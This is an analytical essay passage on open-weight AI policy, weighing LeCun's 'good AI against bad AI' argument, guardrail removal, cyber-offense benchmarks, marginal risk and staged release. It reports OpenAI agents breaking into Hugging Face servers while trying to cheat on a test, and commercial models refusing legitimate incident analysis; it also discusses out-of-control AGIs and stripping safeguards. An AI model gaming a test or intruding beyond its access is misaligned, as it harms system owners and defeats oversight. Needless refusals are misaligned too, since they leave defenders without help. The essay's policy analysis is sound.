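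AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights organisation, argued before the law's adoption that open-source developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems. Without some such protection, nobody could release an open image generator without risking liability, however carefully they made it. But if a removable filter is enough, the developer can comply with the law while copies with the filter removed work as before. A standard based on how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, and on whether the developer tested this before release, would avoid both results.

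Under a stricter rule in Russell's Senate testimony, developers would have to be able to shut down a system and every copy of it. No developer can do this for weights that anyone can download and run on ordinary chips, so the rule would end the open release of weights until locked hardware was in general use.

### Making shared guardrails compulsory

In the 2024 slides where he proposed sharing guardrail objectives, LeCun compared designing them to the familiar task of "law making". But courts and police enforce laws on people who would rather not follow them, whereas a published guardrail objective binds only those who choose to install it. LeCun would probably resist most ways of making the guardrails compulsory, since he also warned in the same slides, in capital letters, that open-source AI must not be "regulated out of existence".

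Technical standards would be the mildest option. Under the AI Act, a developer who follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. If a standards body adopted a shared guardrail objective, using it could become the easiest way to comply. Companies selling robots in Europe would then have a reason to install it, and small firms would not need to invent their own. The public would still be free to alter their copies, so a standard would address developers who omit a guardrail to save time, but not people who want to remove one.

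Hardware could add pressure to keep a guardrail without forbidding anyone to change a model. Petrie and colleagues describe a version of the flexHEG that blocks nothing but can prove to others what its chip is running. A hospital could then admit only robots whose chips prove they are running the shared guardrail, while owners could still modify their robots at home. This preserves most of the openness LeCun wants, and it helps wherever harm requires access to a place or service that somebody controls. It would not help against a system used in private to find software flaws or design a pathogen. It would also have to stop owners from swapping the chip after the check, which Petrie and colleagues call very difficult for military drones.

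Only a general requirement for locked chips would bind people who want an unguarded system and don't need anyone's approval. Whoever decided which rules the chips enforce would have more control over AI than the handful of companies LeCun worries about. Petrie and colleagues recognise that this power could be abused and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. That would favour a short list of guardrails against harms that rival governments all fear, such as engineered pandemics. The list would not cover most of what a community might want from its own assistant. LeCun would presumably welcome that, but governments would still have a veto over what people can run on their own machines.

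## The reply that guarded systems will defeat unguarded ones

LeCun accepts that some people will build bad AI systems, but he expects better systems to stop them, without depending on locked chips or new laws. In a January 2024 interview, TIME asked him what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. He replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, much as police and armies do. Two months later, he gave the same answer on one of his Harvard slides: "Their Evil AI will be taken down by the Good Guys' AI police."

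In 2026 he has relied more on the claim that there is little harm to prevent. In the UN speech that Belshaw transcribed, he called the dangers of hacking and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to "medieval obscurantism". He also said at the event that people can strengthen their own security with a system that detects weaknesses. At VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal, he pointed out that email brought spam and scams, and people fixed those too. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October he had "zero concerns" about that year's rogue agents.

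The claim about defence matters more for the planning systems he hopes to build. In the TIME interview, he cited a RAND Corporation study as evidence that existing language models did not help anyone make a bioweapon, then added that "future systems are a different story". He favoured opening the technology for those systems as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

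His reply needs four premises:

1. People who mean well have more computing power and talent than people who mean harm.
2. Open release speeds them up more than it speeds up attackers.
3. Defence can stop attack when the defender's AI is as good as the attacker's or better.
4. Guardrails do not hold the defender back.

Therefore, guarded systems will prevent most of the serious harm that unguarded copies would otherwise do.

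### More people and more computing power

Worldwide, well-meaning users almost certainly have more resources. Saxe (2026) makes this case for computer security in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more graphics processors. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe thinks defenders have the stronger reason to adopt AI quickly, because they are already losing. Even without AI, a skilled and well-funded team can break into any organisation it likes.

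A larger total does not give defenders the advantage everywhere, because an attacker can concentrate on one target. If defenders divide computing power D equally among N systems and an attacker spends A on one of them, the defenders have more at that point only if

D / N > A

Defenders with 100 times the attacker's computing power and 1,000 systems to protect have a tenth of the attacker's resources at each one. But these systems are different pieces of software, not individual users, and one repair to the Firefox browser protects about 200 million people. Defenders of popular software are therefore much better placed than a factory with its own control system or a clinic with old equipment.

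Good intentions and money don't guarantee competence. LeCun said in an October interview that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. These laboratories are among the best-funded well-meaning organisations, so if he is right, a small company defending itself with an open model may do no better.

Saxe's remark about skilled teams also gives some cause for concern. If experts can already get in anywhere, AI helps non-experts most, and their lack of skill has kept the number of serious attackers down.

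### Whom an open release helps more

When a developer publishes weights, defenders and attackers can download them on the same day. Attackers then lag only if they are slower to put the model to use. Saxe considers speed of adoption decisive. He notes that AI that can help with scams and impersonation has been widely available for a few years, but attackers have not revolutionised their operations with it.

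Openness matters most to defenders with little money. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give these defenders abilities that only a few rich organisations would otherwise have. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, gave a similar reason for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that it wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools. Both companies have a commercial interest in open models, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program cannot count on being invited to a restricted-access scheme.

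How much attackers and defenders gain from an open model also depends on what they would use otherwise. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. Most defenders can accept monitoring. So if a closed model already serves defenders well, releasing an equally capable open one helps attackers more. This argument supports the value of closed models to defenders, but Saxe also wants American companies to release more open weights.

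Defenders currently get a head start because the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this delay on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. Two open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the delay was 6 to 10 months.

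Later estimates of the gap are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability instead, and on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders with the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders have that time only because someone keeps the best weights private. LeCun told the UN that an open, collaborative effort could surpass proprietary systems. If it did, attackers would get the best model at the same time as everyone else. His reply depends on the good AI being better than the bad AI, but open release gives both sides the same model.

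LeCun could answer that openness makes the field progress faster, so an altered copy is soon out of date. This would hinder an attacker who keeps using the old copy, but the attacker can download the new version and alter that too. To win, well-meaning users would need more computing power or would have to put new versions to use sooner, and their ability to do either varies widely.

### Police without a monopoly on force

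The TIME interviewer objected to the comparison with police, arguing that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force and that nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that although police in the United States have a legal monopoly on force, people there can buy guns and many have very powerful weapons.

LeCun's answer shows that a society can function without disarming everybody. But police can usually overpower an armed person because they have more people, better coordination and the authority to search and arrest. Anyone can also copy a file without limit, whereas a gun arms only one person. LeCun also said that guns are a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI is. That may be true, but it makes guns an odd example of how a defence would prevent serious harm.

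Whether defenders can do without a monopoly depends on the kind of attack. In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers more if they can apply the knowledge but would not have found it themselves. It helps defenders more if they can use the knowledge to find a good solution and spread it to everyone who needs it. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence because a company can write one repair and send it to all its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, since some harms exploit features of society or the human body that nobody can patch.

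Software should therefore be where LeCun's reply works best, and defenders have had large successes there. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, reports that Mozilla used the Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, say in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic makes the Mythos models and has an interest in showing that limited release worked. Both results also come from a closed model that Anthropic gave to selected users first, so they are stronger evidence that AI can help defence than that open release does.

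Finding a flaw protects users only after the repair reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do before the repair arrives. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, including repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on research and setup.

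Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost around $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues reported another flaw the model had found, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. The researchers make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. They advise software makers to ship fixes faster and keep them private until they are ready, so in this case defenders would gain from publishing later.

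Tests of attacking ability are limited evidence of how a real contest between attackers and defenders would go. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute warns that they also lacked other protections found in real networks. Results also go out of date quickly. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in 41 tasks on ExploitBench. The strongest closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests from this that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But the same article reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai achieved this by fine-tuning the older model, without a new architecture or pretraining run.

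### Harm so far

If unguarded open models were about to overwhelm defenders, the first signs should have appeared in the autumn of 2026, after Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, wrote in early October that little had changed in more than a month. He concluded that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had cited similar alarms that faded, over OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.

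Within weeks, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began talking about "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he writes "I'm nervous about it" and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. He expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software. He also points out that the Firefox attack is one of several steps, since a criminal still has to get people to visit the harmful page.

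A rise in disclosed flaws may mean that attackers have more to exploit, or that defenders are finding and repairing old faults. Figures for money stolen or services shut down would be more informative if investigators could tell which attacks used an open model. Lambert is right that the predicted disaster had not happened by the end of October, but two months is a short test. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already warned in June that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict these abilities to benign users.

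### Harms that need only one success

LeCun's comparison with spam works for harms that are individually small and that people can recover from, since email is still useful when some scams get through. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, where one successful attack may be enough.

Suppose each of n attempts has the same small probability p of getting past the defence. The chance that none succeeds is

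P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, they have about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping all of 5,000. LeCun uses the same formula to argue that errors accumulate in language models, and it has the same weakness here. The formula leaves out learning from earlier attempts, although one repair may stop thousands of similar attacks. But learning is of little use to defenders after an irreversible disaster.

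Cheap open models make a large number of attempts (n) more likely. At the prices AISI lists, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Opus. Attempts to make a bioweapon would be much fewer because they require a laboratory and materials, and this is the part of LeCun's case that applies best here.

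Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module, discussed the same contest in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He doubts that helpful AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or systems with roughly human abilities across most tasks) could reliably protect the world from ones that nobody controls. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. People would also hesitate to give their own AGIs drastic powers and would expect them to obey laws and respect public opinion, limits that an out-of-control AGI would not have. Byrnes is writing about systems that escape control, but an owner who deliberately deletes the guardrails could create a similar imbalance.

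LeCun's best answer to Byrnes is that the contest would not begin suddenly. He told TIME that designing powerful systems with guardrails will be a long process and that no machine will take over the world the minute someone turns it on. Guarded systems could spend those years repairing software, improving the detection of new diseases and speeding up vaccines, so they would not need to defeat every bad system directly. This is a reasonable hope if defenders use the time. But some defences, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, require construction in millions of buildings, and AI can plan that work far faster than people can do it.

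### Whether guardrails handicap the defender

Under LeCun's planning rule, removing a guardrail never raises the lowest task cost a planner can predict. If two sides have the same world model and computing power, the side without guardrails can therefore plan at least as well as the other, which counts against his reply that guarded systems will defeat unguarded ones.

The result allows a guarded system to tie with an unguarded one, and on many defensive tasks it probably would. When a planner looks for flaws in its owner's software, for example, the best plan may harm nobody, so the guardrail changes nothing. The guarded system is at a disadvantage when its guardrail forbids the most effective defence, such as breaking into the attacker's computer, switching off a network that hospitals also use, or acting before a person has approved the plan.

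Better planning can also offset the disadvantage of having guardrails. In the coffee example, the unguarded robot's plan had a cost of 2 and the guarded robot's plan had a cost of 5. If the guarded robot had more time to search and found a safe route with a cost of 1.5, it would do better than the unguarded one. In general, the guarded side does at least as well if better planning lowers its plan's cost by at least as much as the guardrails raise it. This could work well while the good systems have better world models, but after an open release the attacker has the same world model, so any lead has to come from computing power.

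Hugging Face experienced the handicap directly in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers while trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first asked commercial models to analyse the records of the attack. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code and the guardrails could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers. The staff then ran the open GLM-5.2 on their own machines and completed the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

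Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. But OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun containing the damage and reconstructing events with its own open-source models before OpenAI's teams contacted it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that attackers "don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities without asking anyone's permission.

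The episode is strong evidence that an open model can help a defender in an emergency. But the defenders turned to a model whose guardrails did not block their work, so it is poor evidence that guarded systems defeat unguarded ones. If other defenders draw the same lesson, they will want more models with weak guardrails, and attackers will be able to download them too.

Closed developers could reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance and giving them a version that refuses less. That would have helped Hugging Face if it had been in place before the attack. But the developer would still decide who counts as a defender, and a small firm that has never applied may find out during an attack that it doesn't qualify.

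LeCun's guardrail objectives might cause fewer needless refusals than safety training does. A planner that judges actions by their predicted effects should find no harm in reading hostile code. But like a guardrail on a chip, it could not tell whether a person asking it to find flaws in a program intends to fix them.

### What openness adds to safety

Openness can also improve the guardrails through outside scrutiny, whether or not guarded systems can defeat unguarded ones. Access to the models let independent researchers retrain them and find that tamper-resistant training was weaker than its developers had claimed. Outsiders could likewise search a planner's published cost module for dangerous situations that it scores as harmless, the kind of mistake Byrnes fears. The developer could then fix the module, and anyone who wants a working guardrail could install the new version.

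This kind of scrutiny helps people who keep their guardrails, and it could save many lives if most accidents come from honest users with faulty systems. Developers can get some of this benefit by giving outside testers private access to the weights. The testers then need the company's permission, though, and the company may prefer testers who cause it little trouble.

Closed systems also leave the developer free to remove its own guardrails. Keeping the weights private means fewer people can run an unguarded copy, but it gives those who can a power that nobody else can match. LeCun's fear for culture and democracy is partly about this. A government or company with the only unguarded system would have something close to the monopoly on force that the TIME interviewer had in mind, without necessarily being answerable to the public as police are.

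Supporters of openness add that people should judge a release by what it adds to existing dangers. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models and older technology, such as a search engine:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

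To estimate marginal risk, an analyst identifies a specific threat, then asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how hard the added harm is to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They thought it was low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images made without a person's consent.

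Their first judgement concerned much weaker models. ExploitBench gives some idea of what has changed:

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

These figures come from Z.ai, and NIST, the American standards agency, also measured Kimi K3 at 32 per cent. GLM-5.3 added no ability that Mythos 5 lacked, but it gave an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring a gain of 22 points over Kimi K3, the best of the other open models in the table. To find out what a release adds, one therefore has to compare it with what attackers can actually use, and even then a test score does not translate directly into damage.

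The marginal risk of each open release can also look small while the total risk grows, as OpenAI's researchers warned, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A developer could reasonably reply that holding back its own model would change little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable one, and this is often correct for language models.

The argument that "people can already get this elsewhere" would be much less convincing for the first capable planner of a new architecture. Until others had rebuilt the system, nobody else would have an equivalent, open or closed, so almost everything an unguarded copy could do would count as marginal risk. The marginal benefits would also be large, and defenders would have nothing comparable either.

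### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a system in stages instead of keeping it secret permanently or publishing everything at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, starting with small versions and publishing the largest nine months after the first. The feared wave of automated propaganda did not follow, and some people took this as proof that the caution was unnecessary, but the delay did little harm.

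Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used a shorter delay for GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls while giving selected security partners access. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by requiring organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Days after the GLM-5.3 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged the released model's safeguards too weak to prevent misuse, but accepted that the model can also help defenders.

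How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders can act. If they need time D to put a protection in place and have a head start H, they remain exposed for

exposure = D − H, or zero if H is longer than D

The table below compares Z.ai's two weeks with the gaps of 4 and 7 months that AISI measured between closed and open models. The times defenders need are only examples.

| Time defenders need | Two-week head start | Four months | Seven months |
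|---|---|---|---|
| One week, for a browser update | None | None | None |
| Six months, for equipment that is hard to update | 5.5 months | 2 months | None |
| Two years, for new physical protections | 23.5 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The calculation favours staged release by assuming that defenders know what to protect on the first day, that early users include the people who maintain the vulnerable systems, and that nobody leaks the weights. Two weeks may be enough to repair a browser but is far too short for most other purposes. A developer could instead make the delay long enough for the slowest important defence to be ready, though for some biological threats that could mean years.

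Saxe instead wants companies to offer their best security models widely through monitored services, so that ordinary defenders, not only selected partners, get an advantage over attackers. He also wants American laboratories to release open weights more aggressively, because he thinks it risky for them to abandon that market. AISI is more cautious about openly releasing highly capable hacking models, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards, but it also values open weights for private use and safety research. It recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and says that no current approach guarantees safety.

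A developer could also publish the research but keep the strongest weights private. Bostrom considered a version of this, and Bengio would not release the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. For a new planner, the developer could publish the guardrail design and the weights of small models, let outsiders attack both, and keep the most capable world model on its own computers. Others could eventually rebuild the full system from the paper, but defenders would have had time to study it first.

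LeCun's view of AI progress suggests a timetable for this option, though he has not endorsed it. He told TIME that AI will reach the intelligence of a cat before it reaches that of a person, so researchers could spend years trying to remove the guardrails from cat-level planners before anyone had to decide about stronger ones. Asked in the same interview whether Meta should keep releasing its most powerful models even as they approached human-level intelligence, he said that "the first-order answer is yes".
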